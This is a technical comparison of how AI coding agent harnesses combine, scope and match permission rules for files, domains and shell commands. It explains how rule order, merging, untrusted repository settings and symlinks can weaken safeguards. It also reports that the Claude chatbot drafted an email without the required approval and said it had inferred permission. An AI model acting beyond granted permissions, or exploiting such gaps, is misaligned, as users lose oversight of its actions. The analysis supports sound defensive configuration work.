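In Codex, the rule is necessary because, according to OpenAI, the sandbox makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, and a commit has to write there. But a rule for all of `git` also moves commands such as `git status` outside the sandbox, where they didn't need to run. Any scripts that `git` starts run outside the sandbox too. A rule for `git commit` alone would satisfy much of line 2 and exempt fewer commands from the sandbox, but it would no longer be a literal translation.

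Adding line 2 in Claude Code's auto mode may make the agent less safe. By default, the reviewing model blocks force pushes, which overwrite history on the server, and commands such as `git reset --hard` that it treats as discarding uncommitted work. A matching allow rule decides the call before it reaches the reviewing model, and `git` rules are not among the broad ones that Anthropic lists as ignored in this mode. Line 3 would bring back a prompt for pushes, but `git reset --hard` would run unreviewed. A team that wrote line 2 to avoid interruptions in Manual mode would probably be better off leaving it out in auto mode, which seldom interrupts anyway.

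### What users' settings did in practice

Everything above is based on documentation. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out the permission settings of five commercial agents and compared them with 21 research proposals. They found 30 proposals between April and early June 2026 by following citations from influential papers, then dropped nine that were out of scope. They classified each system by how users state a policy, how the system derives its internal policy from that statement, and how it enforces the result. Some systems take no policy statement from users, while others accept plain language, choices from a fixed menu, structured rules or arbitrary code. For enforcement, some systems rely on the agent to comply, while others use a model's judgement, ordinary program code or the user's decisions in real time.

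Twelve of the proposals try to reduce the work of specifying permissions, eleven base their policies on formal methods, and twelve enforce their policies deterministically. Asking the user is counted as deterministic enforcement in this classification. None of the proposals fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

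The commercial agents were the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. Where an agent allowed it, the researchers connected a test Gmail account or a local folder, gave the agent tasks under each available setting, and then revoked access. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action a permission covered and offered no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex users could switch the reviewing model on or off only for all tools at once. Claude Cowork kept a folder permission in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app.

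These observations were made over a few weeks on closed products, which did not include Claude Code. The method is also more likely to capture options that appear in menus. For example, Michael and Roesner class Codex as offering a choice among fixed options, although its rules files fit their category of structured rules.

The Claude chatbot had three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" (its version of "ask") and "Blocked". Researchers found that with "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the call as requiring no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. That is weak evidence of the real cause, but the log entry doesn't depend on it. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026. The only setting they found that prevented it was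 "Blocked", and they reported the problem to Anthropic on 2 July.

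## Which rule wins when several match

Every `git push` matches two lines of the example policy. Line 2 allows all `git` commands, and line 3 requires a prompt before a push. To treat line 3 as the exception, a harness needs a combining rule, which is a fixed procedure for choosing between matching rules. Six of the harnesses introduced earlier document one. Given the same two lines, some of them prompt the user, while others can push without prompting.

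### Six procedures

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic says a more specific rule gets no preference. If the team has an ask rule for `git push` and a developer adds an allow rule for exactly `git push origin main`, Claude Code still asks.

Codex names its three decisions `forbidden`, `prompt` and `allow`, and OpenAI states that the most restrictive one wins when several rules match. On the earlier scale, deny < ask < allow, both harnesses therefore return the lowest decision among the matching rules.

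Zed does the same with user-written rules. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, it checks `always_deny`, then `always_confirm`, then `always_allow`. Before all three, it checks a few built-in rules that no setting can switch off. These block terminal commands that would recursively delete places such as the home directory or the root of the disk. If no pattern matches, Zed uses the tool's own default, or a global default if the tool has none.

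Docker Agent swaps the last two steps, so it checks deny, then allow, then ask, and returns the first decision that matches. Docker states that an ask rule does not override a matching allow rule. An ask rule in a configuration file therefore works more like a default than a restriction, because it applies only to calls that no deny or allow rule covers.

A rule's position in its file has no effect in these four harnesses. OpenCode instead applies the last matching rule, so its examples put broad rules first and exceptions after them. When a single call involves several resources, such as a patch that changes three files, OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each file and applies the strictest result, so one denied file blocks the whole patch.

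Gemini CLI gives every rule a number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins. The author of a rule chooses a priority from 0 to 999, and Gemini CLI combines it with a base number for the tier, or level, that the rule comes from:

final priority = tier base + (rule priority / 1000)

Google lists five tiers: default (1), extension (2), workspace (3), user (4) and admin (5). A user's rule always falls between 4.000 and 4.999, and an administrator's rule starts at 5.000, so no priority can move a rule into the next tier. Within a tier, the rule that was given the higher priority wins.

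The worked examples on the same page don't fit this table. Google gives 3.100 for a user rule with priority 100 and 4.020 for an admin rule with priority 20, but the formula and the table give 4.100 and 5.020. The workspace example is also too low by one. An older version of the page had only three tiers, with user at 2 and admin at 3, so the examples probably date from an intermediate version that had no extension tier. The tiers in the examples keep the same order either way, so the error doesn't affect which rule wins, but it would mislead someone who wrote a translator or a test from the examples.

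### One push, two matching rules

Suppose the team writes line 2 as an allow rule for all `git` commands and line 3 as an ask rule for `git push`, both in the same settings file. The model then requests a plain `git push`.

| Harness | Which decision wins | Result for `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | asks |
| Codex | the strictest | asks |
| Zed | built-in rules, then deny, confirm, allow | asks |
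| Docker Agent | deny, then allow, then ask | runs without a prompt |
| OpenCode | the last matching rule | asks if line 3 comes after line 2, otherwise runs |
| Gemini CLI | the highest final priority | asks if line 3 has the higher number, otherwise runs |

Docker Agent is the only one of the six harnesses in which no arrangement of these two rules produces the prompt. Docker's sample policy contains an ask rule for `git push`, which works because none of the sample's allow rules matches a push. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule. The team could allow `git commit`, `git add` and other subcommands one by one, but the session's safety mode would then apply to any subcommand the team forgot and, in some modes, to the push itself. The conservative choice is to deny `git push`, which stops the agent from pushing at all.

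In OpenCode, the team gets the result it wants if it copies the example policy in its written order, with the general rule before the exception. This is partly luck, because the result depends on the order. A script that sorts the rules alphabetically, or merges two lists and puts the general rules last, can remove the prompt without changing any rule.

With Gemini CLI, the team has to give each rule a priority. If both rules are in a user's file, priorities of 100 for line 2 and 200 for line 3 become 4.100 and 4.200, and the harness asks the user before running the push. If the numbers are swapped, the push runs without asking. Google's examples often use a priority of 100, so someone who copied two of them would create a tie, and Google doesn't document how ties are resolved. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions in such programs, describes priorities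 as "flexible; easy to misorder", which seems fair.

The tiers do give line 3 some protection. Gemini CLI's `yolo` mode approves every tool through a built-in rule, and built-in rules belong to the lowest tier. The formula ranks the team's ask rule above that approval, so a push should still trigger a prompt in `yolo` mode.

A user's later approvals can also change the result. When OpenCode asks about a push, the user can choose "Allow always", which saves an allow rule for that project. The saved rule never overrides a configured deny, but it allows later matching calls that would otherwise require asking the user. Line 3 can therefore stop having any effect even though it is still in the file. In Claude Code, Codex and Zed, an added allow rule can't do this, because a matching ask rule takes precedence over it.

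### A broad deny with a narrow allow

Lines 2 and 3 pair a broad permission with a narrow restriction. Anthropic documents the opposite case with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud. One rule denies every `aws` command and another allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Whoever wrote these rules presumably wants the agent to list files and do nothing else with `aws`. Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

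Codex, Zed and Docker Agent also refuse it. Docker Agent checks deny rules first. In Docker's example, a user denies every `sudo` command, an agent's file allows `sudo apt update`, and the denial wins. OpenCode runs the listing if the allow rule comes last. Its documentation uses this order for skills (packaged instructions an agent can load), with a first rule that denies all skills and a second that allows one. Gemini CLI runs the listing if the allow rule has the higher final priority.

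Docker Agent therefore gives the same result as Claude Code on this pair of rules but a different result on the previous pair. Someone who tested only whether a deny overrides an allow would wrongly conclude that the two harnesses combine rules identically, and wouldn't discover the difference until the first push went through.

Line 5 of the example policy allows one tool of an MCP server and refuses the rest, so it has the same structure as the `aws` case.

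An author can still get close to the intended result in Claude Code by leaving out the broad deny rule and keeping only the allow rule for `aws s3 ls`. That command then runs, and the handling of other `aws` commands depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running them. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses them, as the author wanted, along with everything else that would have prompted. The ban now depends on a session setting instead of a rule, so it no longer holds if someone starts a session in another mode.

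Claude Code makes one exception to its usual procedure. In the deny or ask rules for file paths, a pattern that starts with `!` exempts files from patterns listed before it. If a deny list blocks `*.env` and then has `!sample.env`, the agent can read `sample.env` and no other file with that ending. Order matters here, because the same `!` pattern placed first exempts nothing. The exemption applies only to rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't use it to unblock a file that the organisation has blocked.

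If the strictest decision wins, anyone can read a deny rule on its own and know that no other permission rule cancels it. Two people can also combine their files in either order and get the same policy. The drawback is the difficulty with exceptions described earlier. Ordered and numbered rules avoid that difficulty, but readers must check the rules that outrank a deny rule to know what it does.

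Translating from Claude Code to OpenCode is therefore easier than the reverse. A Claude Code list gives the same results in OpenCode if the allow rules come first, then the ask rules, then the deny rules, and no other file adds rules after them. This holds at least for calls that match a rule. An OpenCode list that denies something and then makes an exception has no equally simple counterpart in Claude Code.

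### Organisation, user and project

The rules so far all came from one file, but an organisation, a user and a project may each supply rules. A harness then has to pool them, rank them or let one file replace another.

Claude Code pools the permission rules from every level, including user and project settings. A deny rule from any level blocks the call, even if a rule from another level allows it. An organisation's managed settings rank highest in that nobody can loosen them, but users can add their own restrictions. An administrator can also turn on a setting that makes managed settings the only source of permission rules.

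Codex pools its command rules in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator's rules can only prompt or forbid. They merge with everyone else's, and the strictest decision wins. OpenAI's sample includes a rule that prompts before `git push` and `git commit`. In a company that adopted that rule, line 3 would hold whether or not the team wrote it, and line 2 would fail for every commit.

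Codex applies "strictest wins" to its command rules but not to its other settings, so a translator that used it throughout would get those settings wrong. For most administrator requirements, such as the permitted sandbox modes, Codex checks sources in order, from the cloud service to a file on the machine, and uses the first one that sets the field. If an administrator assigns different requirements to different groups, Codex applies only those of the first group that matches the user. For ordinary configuration values, OpenAI's *Config basics* gives a different order, from highest precedence to lowest: command-line options, the chosen profile, the project's files, the user's file and the system's file.

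Gemini CLI ranks the levels instead of pooling them, so an organisation's allow rule can override a user's deny rule. An administrator's allow rule with priority 0 has a final priority of 5.000, which beats the 4.999 of a user's deny rule with priority 999. In Claude Code, the user's deny rule would win. Employees can therefore be stricter than their employer in Claude Code, but not always in Gemini CLI. In both harnesses, a user's allow rule cannot override an organisation's deny rule.

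OpenCode places rules from lower-priority configuration first and an agent's own rules last, so the agent's rules override the other permission rules. If a project defines an agent whose last rule allows all shell commands, that rule overrides line 3 for that agent. For firm bans, OpenCode has a separate list called `policies`, which can only deny and which it applies after the permission rules and any saved approvals. Global policies and those that an organisation manages centrally override the project's configuration.

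Docker Agent merges a user's global rules with those in the configuration file of the agent being run. A global deny rule applies whatever the file contains, but a global ask rule may not, because allow rules from either source take precedence over ask rules from either source. A stranger's file can't override the user's safety mode, but if it allows all `git` commands, it overrides the user's global rule to ask before pushes. Only a deny rule or a session-level ask rule would reliably prevent this.

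Merging can also loosen a policy, as it does in Cursor's editor. The lists in Cursor's *permissions.json reference* contain only commands and tools that may run without approval, so there are no deny rules to take precedence. Cursor combines the user's file with the repository's, and a command listed in either runs without approval. An administrator's list takes precedence over both files, and neither can add to it.

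The joined list replaces the one a developer has built up in Cursor's settings window. Suppose a developer has put `git` on the settings list, and a colleague then commits a `permissions.json` whose terminal list contains only `cargo build`. Line 2 stops working for the developer, although the colleague only meant to permit one more command. The mistake at least errs toward permitting too little, and Cursor's settings window shows that the file has overridden the developer's list.

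An organisation's rules can only win if the harness loads them. Gemini CLI ignores the standard directory of admin policies if its ownership or write permissions are wrong. This stops ordinary users from planting rules there, but an administrator's mistake with those settings also disables the organisation's rules there. Codex fetches cloud-managed requirements when a user signs in and stores a copy. If the fetch fails and it has no valid copy, it continues without the requirements. A network fault can therefore make two machines with the same assigned policy behave differently for a while.

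### When a repository's own rules load

A team would naturally store the example policy in the project's repository, where every member gets it with the code. But people download repositories from strangers, and a harness that immediately applied a repository's rules would let those strangers decide what the agent may do.

Claude Code and Codex differ in which project settings they apply before the user trusts the project. In Claude Code, a project's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. Deny and ask rules apply immediately, because they can only restrict the agent. Codex skips the whole project layer, including its configuration, hooks and rules, until the user trusts the project. If the team's repository contains line 4, the ban on `curl`, the ban applies to a new colleague who hasn't yet trusted the folder in Claude Code but not in Codex.

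Claude Code's approach seems better for restrictions, since a hostile repository gains little by forbidding things. Joshi's catalogue includes a similar condition that every harness should satisfy: allow rules and other settings in a project file that widen access take effect only after the person trusts the folder. The condition passed its tests in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, but Joshi acknowledges that the case for applying it to other harnesses is based on reasoning rather than tests.

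Trust also affects unattended jobs. Claude Code never shows the trust dialog in headless mode, and if nobody has already trusted the folder, it skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning. Line 2 then has no effect on a fresh build server. A run in Manual mode can't prompt for approval there either, so `git commit` may work on every developer's laptop and fail on the server with the same file.

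Moving the rules to a developer's local settings file avoids the trust dialog only if Git doesn't track that file. Claude Code normally applies local settings without asking for trust, but it treats a tracked file as part of the repository and holds back its allow rules.

Gemini CLI currently offers no way to ship a policy with a project. Google warns that the workspace tier, which covers files in a project's policy directory, doesn't work, and recommends user or admin policies instead. If a team commits the example policy to that directory, neither its permissions nor its bans take effect. Each member has to copy the rules to a personal directory, where they apply to every project on the machine.

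### What XACML spells out

XACML, the access-control standard mentioned earlier, dealt with the same problem by giving each procedure a name. OASIS, the standards body that publishes it, defines several combining algorithms in version 3.0:

- Deny-overrides returns deny if any rule denies.
- Permit-overrides returns permit if any rule permits.
- First-applicable reads the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies.
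- Only-one-applicable, which works on whole policies, treats it as an error if more than one applies.

Most of the harnesses use a procedure close to one of these. Claude Code, Codex and Zed use deny-overrides with an extra level for "ask". OpenCode uses first-applicable but reads the list from the bottom, and Gemini CLI uses first-applicable after sorting the rules by priority. Docker Agent uses deny-overrides between deny and allow, then lets allow override ask. None of the six uses permit-overrides, in which an allow rule overrides a deny rule regardless of position or priority. None reports an overlap like the one between lines 2 and 3 as an error.

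In XACML, every policy and every set of policies must identify its combining algorithm in a required attribute. The settings files of the six harnesses have no such field, so the algorithm depends on which program reads them. Line 2 followed by line 3 is therefore an incomplete policy until someone knows which harness will load it.

The standard also distinguishes a refusal from the absence of any applicable rule. Deny-overrides returns "NotApplicable" if no rule matches, and something else has to turn that into a decision. Policy authors who want a definite answer can choose deny-unless-permit, which denies by default, or permit-unless-deny, which permits by default. In agent harnesses, as the previous section showed, the default depends on modes and built-in rules that may not appear in the policy file.

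Errors produce a separate result, "Indeterminate". In version 3.0, deny-overrides tracks whether a faulty rule could have denied the request. If it could have, and another rule permits the request, the result is Indeterminate. A harness that drops faulty rules when it loads the file loses this information. Claude Code, for example, skips an MCP rule in a settings file if the rule contains parentheses. It reports the rule as invalid, but a deny rule skipped this way has no effect.

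OASIS describes the algorithms in both English and pseudo-code, and states that only the pseudo-code is binding. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who formalized XACML 3.0, argue that defining a standard in English paragraphs "leads to misinterpretation and ambiguity". The Gemini CLI page is a small example, because its table and worked numbers disagree and it has no statement of which one is binding.

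XACML helps less with "ask" because its rules can only permit or deny. The closest equivalent is a permit with an obligation, an action that the enforcing program must carry out along with the decision, such as getting a person's approval. XACML 3.0 defines no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcing program's developers have to agree separately on what each one means. A program that doesn't understand an obligation must deny access, which is the safer outcome.

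Obligations can also get lost when rules are combined. Suppose line 2 becomes a plain permit and line 3 a permit that requires approval. Permit-overrides stops at the first permit it finds and may evaluate the rules in any order, so the result may or may not include the approval requirement. OASIS acknowledges that the obligations returned are not deterministic in this case and provides an ordered variant of the algorithm.

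Named algorithms can change as well. XACML 3.0 has a newer deny-overrides that treats errors differently from the original, but it lists both under separate identifiers, so an old policy keeps its meaning. The draft of version 4.0, which OASIS published in September 2024, removes the older algorithms and only-one-applicable. A policy that names a removed algorithm would need a new one, but its author would know that from the identifier. By contrast, when Gemini CLI went from three tiers to five, users' policy files did not record which numbering they were written for.

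## How file path patterns match

A harness has to find the rules that match a call before its combining rule can choose among them. For files, which rules match depends on how the harness interprets path patterns. `secrets/*` is a valid pattern in Claude Code, OpenCode, Codex and Cursor, but it doesn't reliably cover the same files in all four.

Most harnesses use some form of glob, which Microsoft's *file globbing* defines as a wildcard pattern for matching file and directory names. Usually `*` stands for any run of characters and `?` for exactly one, so `*.txt` matches every name that ends in `.txt`. The other rules mostly differ, because shells, Git and programming languages each have their own version and no specification covers them all. In a typical Unix shell, for example, `*.env` doesn't match a file named `.env`, because the shell's `*` doesn't match a dot at the start of a name.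 In Claude Code, `*.env` does match it, so a developer who checked the pattern by listing files in a terminal would get the wrong answer.

Claude Code uses the syntax of `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should leave out of a project's history. Docker Agent's patterns follow a matching function from the Go programming language, with some extensions. VS Code's globs can list alternatives in braces, according to Microsoft's *Glob Patterns Reference*, so `{**/*.html,**/*.txt}` covers two file types that would take two lines in a `.gitignore` file. Zed and Gemini CLI match file paths with regular expressions, which are more powerful. A dot in a regular expression stands for any character, so `.env` also matches part of `myenv.py`.

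### Stars, bare names and leading slashes

The table compares five harnesses that use globs or similar patterns. The Claude Code entries apply to version 2.1.292 or later, and the OpenCode entries to version 2. The Codex entries cover permission profiles, a beta feature that combines file and network limits. The pages for Cursor's command-line agent and Docker Agent are undated.

| Harness | Does `*` cross a slash? | Does a bare `.env` match in subfolders? | What does a leading `/` mean? | Does `~/` mean the home directory? | Does letter case matter? |
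|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | yes | a folder tied to the settings file | yes | not stated for paths |
| OpenCode | yes | no | an absolute path | yes, and so does `$HOME/` | not on Windows |
| Codex profiles | no | no | an absolute path | yes | not stated |
| Cursor command line | not stated | not stated | an absolute path | not stated | not stated |
| Docker Agent | yes, at least at the end | no | an absolute path | not stated | no |

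In OpenCode, a pattern has to match the whole path, and `*` matches any characters, including slashes. A rule for `.env` therefore covers only the file at the top of the project, while `*.env` covers `.env` files at every level but also covers `prod.env`. A team that wants to match only files named `.env`, at any level, needs two patterns, `.env` and `*/.env`.

In Claude Code, by contrast, `*` does not match a slash, but a bare file name still matches at any level below the current directory, as it does in Git. A bare `.env` pattern doesn't match files in parent directories, so a `.env` there stays readable unless the pattern is `//**/.env`, which covers the whole disk.

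Codex has neither convention. OpenAI suggests writing `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env` to cover three levels, which implies that `*.env` alone doesn't cover all three. The alternative is `**/*.env`, where `**` stands for any number of folders. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for files matching such a pattern before it starts the sandbox, and a setting limits how deep it searches. With a limit of 3, the rule might miss a `.env` file below that depth, even though the pattern matches files at any depth.

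Docker gives `sudo*` as a pattern that matches `sudo rm -rf /`, so a star at the end of a pattern can match a slash. The Go function that Docker builds on doesn't let a star match a slash, and Docker's examples don't make clear whether a star elsewhere in a pattern can match one.

Windows and most Macs treat `.env` and `.ENV` as the same file. OpenCode ignores case only on Windows, so on a Mac a rule for `.env` can miss `.ENV` even when both names refer to the same file. Zed ignores case by default but lets whoever writes a rule make it case-sensitive.

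OpenCode expands `~` and `$HOME` to the home directory path only in rules about files and directories. In shell rules they remain plain text, so `~/notes` matches only those literal characters.

### Where Claude Code anchors a pattern

Claude Code has four ways to begin a path. Two slashes mean the root of the disk, `~/` means the home directory, and `./` or no prefix means the current directory. A single slash means a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule.

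Anthropic gives the example of the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)`. In a project's settings, the rule blocks the `secrets` folder in the session's primary working directory. In a user's personal settings, it blocks `~/.claude/secrets`, a folder that few people have. A developer might well move the rule to their personal settings to protect every project, but it would protect none of them, even though it would still be valid. Anthropic recommends a `//` or `~/` path for such rules.

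In Claude Code, the same rule can match different paths depending on where the session starts. When someone starts a session in a subfolder of a repository, Claude Code usually keeps the local settings file at the repository's root, but Anthropic says that a leading slash in that file refers to the session's working directory. A rule for `/secrets` therefore covers `app/secrets` in a session started in `app`, and `app/api/secrets` in one started in `app/api`.

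An older edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described paths starting with a single slash as relative to the project root and didn't mention the settings file. A translator based on that page would resolve the paths in personal rules against the wrong directory, whether the product has since changed or only its description has.

A rule copied from Cursor to Claude Code can look right but fail to protect the intended file. Cursor gives `Read(/etc/passwd)` as an example of a rule that blocks access to a system file. In a Claude Code project file, the same text refers to `etc/passwd` inside the project. Similarly, a Cursor rule such as `Write(**/*.key)` stops the agent from changing private keys. Claude Code accepts a `Write` rule with a path but ignores it when the agent edits a file, because it checks edits only against `Edit` and `Read` rules.

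### Patterns that reach further in a deny rule

In Claude Code, which folders a pattern covers can also depend on whether the rule is an allow, deny or ask rule. `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder in the current directory when it is an allow rule, but a deny or ask rule with the same pattern covers every folder named `src` below the current directory, including any under `vendor`. An allow rule needs `**/src/**` to cover them all. This difference affects only relative patterns with a single folder name, so `/src/**` and `src/components/**` each cover the same files in every kind of rule.

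In a `.gitignore` file, a slash at the start or in the middle of a pattern anchors it to one directory level, so `src/**` would match only inside the top-level `src` directory. The allow rule works the same way, but the deny rule treats `src/**` more like Git treats `src/`, which matches at any depth because its only slash is at the end.

Claude Code treats malformed patterns similarly. If a path can't serve as a gitignore pattern, a deny rule still protects that exact path, but an allow rule approves nothing. Both choices are cautious and seem right for someone who uses only Claude Code, but they make translation harder. A translator has to know whether a rule allows or denies before converting its pattern, because `src/**` covers different files in each case. If the deny rule were copied unchanged into OpenCode, it would no longer cover the nested folders, so the translation would be more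 permissive than the original.

Exceptions also differ between harnesses. In Claude Code, a pattern starting with `!` exempts files from an earlier deny or ask rule. Claude Code reads these patterns relative to the current directory, whatever prefix follows the `!`, so they can't exempt files from a rule that starts with `/`, `~/` or `//`. They also can't exempt a file inside a folder that another rule blocks as a whole. If `secrets/**` is denied, for example, the files in `secrets/public` stay blocked even after `!secrets/public/**` is added.

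Codex profiles allow exceptions within a denied directory, because a more specific path overrides a broader one. OpenAI's example denies `~/Documents` and then makes `~/Documents/codex` writable. "Deny" takes precedence only between equally specific entries. Codex's command rules work differently, in that the strictest decision always applies. OpenCode treats `!` as an ordinary character and needs no special symbol for exceptions, because a later rule overrides an earlier one.

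### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another file or folder. If `project/key` is a link to `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a program that opens the first path gets the private key stored at the second. A rule could match either path. The UT Austin slides describe the danger: "The name is inside /repo; the object is outside it." Their remedy is to follow the link, then check where it leads.

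Claude Code checks both names. Let *n* be the path the model requests and *t* the file it resolves to. A rule with pattern *p* applies as follows:

- allow: *p* matches *n* **and** *p* matches *t*
- deny: *p* matches *n* **or** *p* matches *t*

Suppose a user allows reads in `./project/**` and denies them in `~/.ssh/**`, and `project/key` is a symlink to a file in `~/.ssh`. The allow rule doesn't apply, because it matches the requested path but not the real file. Claude Code refuses the read because the deny rule matches the real file.

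The path in a rule may also contain a link. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and since version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule for `//etc/**` also blocks the files under `/private/etc`. Links can change between the permission check and the read, so when Claude Code opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location it approved. If a path can't be resolved, for example because two links point at each other, the file tools reject it.

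For an explicit path outside the project, OpenCode matches rules against only the canonical path, which is the real location after following any links. This stops an innocent-looking name from hiding an external target. But suppose `~/reference` is a link to `/data/reference` and a user denies `~/reference/*`. OpenCode expands the `~` in the rule, but its documentation doesn't mention following links there, so the rule would probably not match a request that resolves to `/data/reference`. The read would then go ahead, because OpenCode's base policy allows external paths. Users can avoid the problem by writing the real location in the rule.

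For files inside the project, OpenCode matches patterns against the path relative to the project folder. It doesn't document whether it follows links before matching, so a translator can't assume that Claude Code's protection carries over.

### Paths inside JSON

Gemini CLI has no separate syntax for paths. A rule names a tool and can add `argsPattern`, a regular expression for the tool's inputs. Google explains that the harness writes all the inputs of a call as one string of JSON, a text format for structured data, and tests the expression against that string. If a tool's input is named `file_path`, a request for `api/.env` becomes:

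`{"file_path":"api/.env"}`

In a regular expression, `$` normally marks the end of the text. Here the text ends with a quotation mark and a brace, so `\.env$` doesn't match. The pattern `\.env"` works because the closing quotation mark shows where the path ends, but it also matches `prod.env`. To match only files named `.env`, an author could write `[/"]\.env"`, which requires a slash or an opening quotation mark before the name. Windows paths need further care because each backslash appears twice in JSON.

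The string being matched contains every input, including the text to be written. A deny rule with the loose pattern `\.env`, meant to stop edits to `.env`, would also stop the agent from writing a README that mentions the file. A loose pattern in an allow rule is worse, because it can permit actions the rule was not meant to cover.

### Two patterns on one directory tree

Take a small project, with the agent started in `app`:

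```
app/
├── .env
├── api/
│   ├── .env
│   └── secrets/
│       └── key.txt
└── secrets/
    ├── token.txt
    └── prod/
        └── db.txt
```

The team copies the same patterns into four harnesses as rules that deny file reads, using each harness's syntax around the pattern. In Codex, the patterns go in the part of the profile that covers the workspace. "Unclear" means the vendor's documentation isn't enough to determine the result.

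| Pattern | File | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex profile | Cursor command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | `.env` | matches | matches | matches | matches |
| `.env` | `api/.env` | matches | no match | no match | unclear |
| `*.env` | `api/.env` | matches | matches | no match | unclear |
| `secrets/*` | `secrets/token.txt` | matches | matches | matches | matches |
| `secrets/*` | `secrets/prod/db.txt` | unclear | matches | unclear | unclear |
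| `secrets/*` | `api/secrets/key.txt` | unclear | no match | no match | probably no match |
| `secrets/**` | `secrets/prod/db.txt` | matches | matches | matches | matches |
| `secrets/**` | `api/secrets/key.txt` | matches | no match | no match | probably no match |

The uncertainty about `secrets/*` in Claude Code comes from gitignore. According to Git's manual, `foo/*` matches the folder `foo/bar` but not the file `foo/bar/hello.c`. But when Git ignores a folder, it also ignores everything inside. If Claude Code does the same, a deny rule for `secrets/*` blocks the folder `prod` and therefore `db.txt` inside it. A similar question arises in Codex, where denying a folder also denies its contents. For `api/secrets/key.txt`, Git's rule about middle slashes suggests no match, but Anthropic's wider reading of deny patterns, which it illustrates only with `**`, could also apply to `secrets/*`.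 `secrets/**` would be a better choice for the team because its result in Claude Code is documented.

`*.env` looks like the safest single pattern to copy for line 1 of the example policy, but in Codex it has to be written as `**/*.env`. The team also has to decide which files count as "`.env` files". Developers often keep `.env.local` for one machine's secrets and `.env.example` as a template without secrets. `*.env` covers neither, while Cursor's sample rule, `Read(.env*)`, covers both at the top level. OpenCode's base policy requires approval before reading `*.env` and `*.env.*`, except for `*.env.example`. If the team adds its own deny rule for `*.env.*`, that rule comes later and cancels the exception, so the team has to repeat the exception.

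Some harnesses can't express line 1 in their path rules. Zed's list of tools that patterns can control includes tools for editing, deleting, moving and copying files, but none for reading them. A VS Code setting can require approval before the agent edits `**/.env`, but Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that these rules don't prevent reads. In the forum thread *Read files outside the project folder*, which concerns Cursor 2.4 and 2.5, a staff member explained that the agent in Cursor's editor (not its command-line agent) could read files without confirmation and that only files listed in `.cursorignore` were blocked. A similarly named `.claudeignore` file has no effect in Claude Code.

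Even in a harness that can protect reads, a path rule covers only some of the ways an agent can read a file. Claude Code makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply read-deny rules to its search tools. OpenCode matches its search tool's rules against the search text rather than the path being searched, so a read rule for `*.env` doesn't apply to searches. Whether a file rule also restricts commands and scripts depends partly on the sandbox.

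### Web domains

Website patterns are more consistent across harnesses. In Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's command-line agent, `example.com` matches only that host, and `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself. Codex also has `**.example.com`, which matches both the host and its subdomains, and a translator can replace it with two rules in the other harnesses. Rules that match the same hosts still aren't equivalent, because Codex patterns limit where sandboxed commands can connect, while patterns in the other two control a tool for fetching pages.

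Claude Code gives the star a narrower meaning in most other positions. `example.*` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, because the star can't match a dot there. Otherwise anyone could register a domain that satisfied the rule.

OpenCode and Zed match the whole web address instead of just the host. A star in an OpenCode pattern also matches slashes here, so an allow rule should include the protocol and full host name, as in `https://example.com/*`. Zed's sample expression `github\.com` matches those characters anywhere in an address, so it is looser than `github.com` in Claude Code. According to Microsoft, approving `https://example.com` in a VS Code Copilot session doesn't approve `http://example.com` or subdomains. A Claude Code rule for `example.com` checks only the host name, so translating the VS Code approval into that rule would also approve the unencrypted site.

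## How shell commands are read before rules apply

A harness can test a file path or a domain against a pattern directly, because each is a single value. A shell command needs more work first, because it is a short program in the shell's own language. According to the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), a shell breaks a line of text into words and operators and groups them into simple and compound commands. It then expands the words, for example by turning `*.ts` into a list of matching file names, and sets up any redirection of input or output before it starts a program. GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation* lists nearly the same steps for Bash, a widely used shell.

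A harness has to judge a command before the shell processes it, so it has to predict part of what the shell will do. The command's text isn't always enough to do so. Under POSIX, the shell runs each complete command before it reads the next one, so an earlier command can change how the shell interprets a later one. The text also doesn't show which file names a wildcard will expand to. Anthropic says that Claude Code runs `ls *.ts` without asking, because no option of `ls` can change anything. With `find`, an unquoted star leads to a prompt in Manual mode, because the star could expand to a file name that `find` would treat as an option, such as `-delete`.

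Take the command `timeout 30 npm test && git status`. It runs the tests for at most 30 seconds and, if they pass, shows the state of the repository. Before a rule for `npm test` can apply to it, a harness has four jobs:

1. Parse the text, so that `&&` counts as an operator here but as plain text in `git commit -m "build && test"`.
2. Split the line into `timeout 30 npm test` and `git status`.
3. Normalise each part, here by removing `timeout 30`, which only limits how long the tests may run.
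4. Match `npm test` against the pattern in each rule.

Harnesses differ in how many of these jobs they do.

### Six procedures for reading a command

| Harness | Documentation as of | What a rule is compared with | Form of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | October 2026 | the text of each command, without certain wrappers | text with `*` |
| Codex | May 2026 | each command's list of arguments, or the whole script | the first words of the list |
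| Gemini CLI | August 2026 | the call's inputs as JSON, with chains checked part by part | a prefix or a regular expression |
| OpenCode | October 2026 | one or more command strings from a scanner | text with `*` and `?` |
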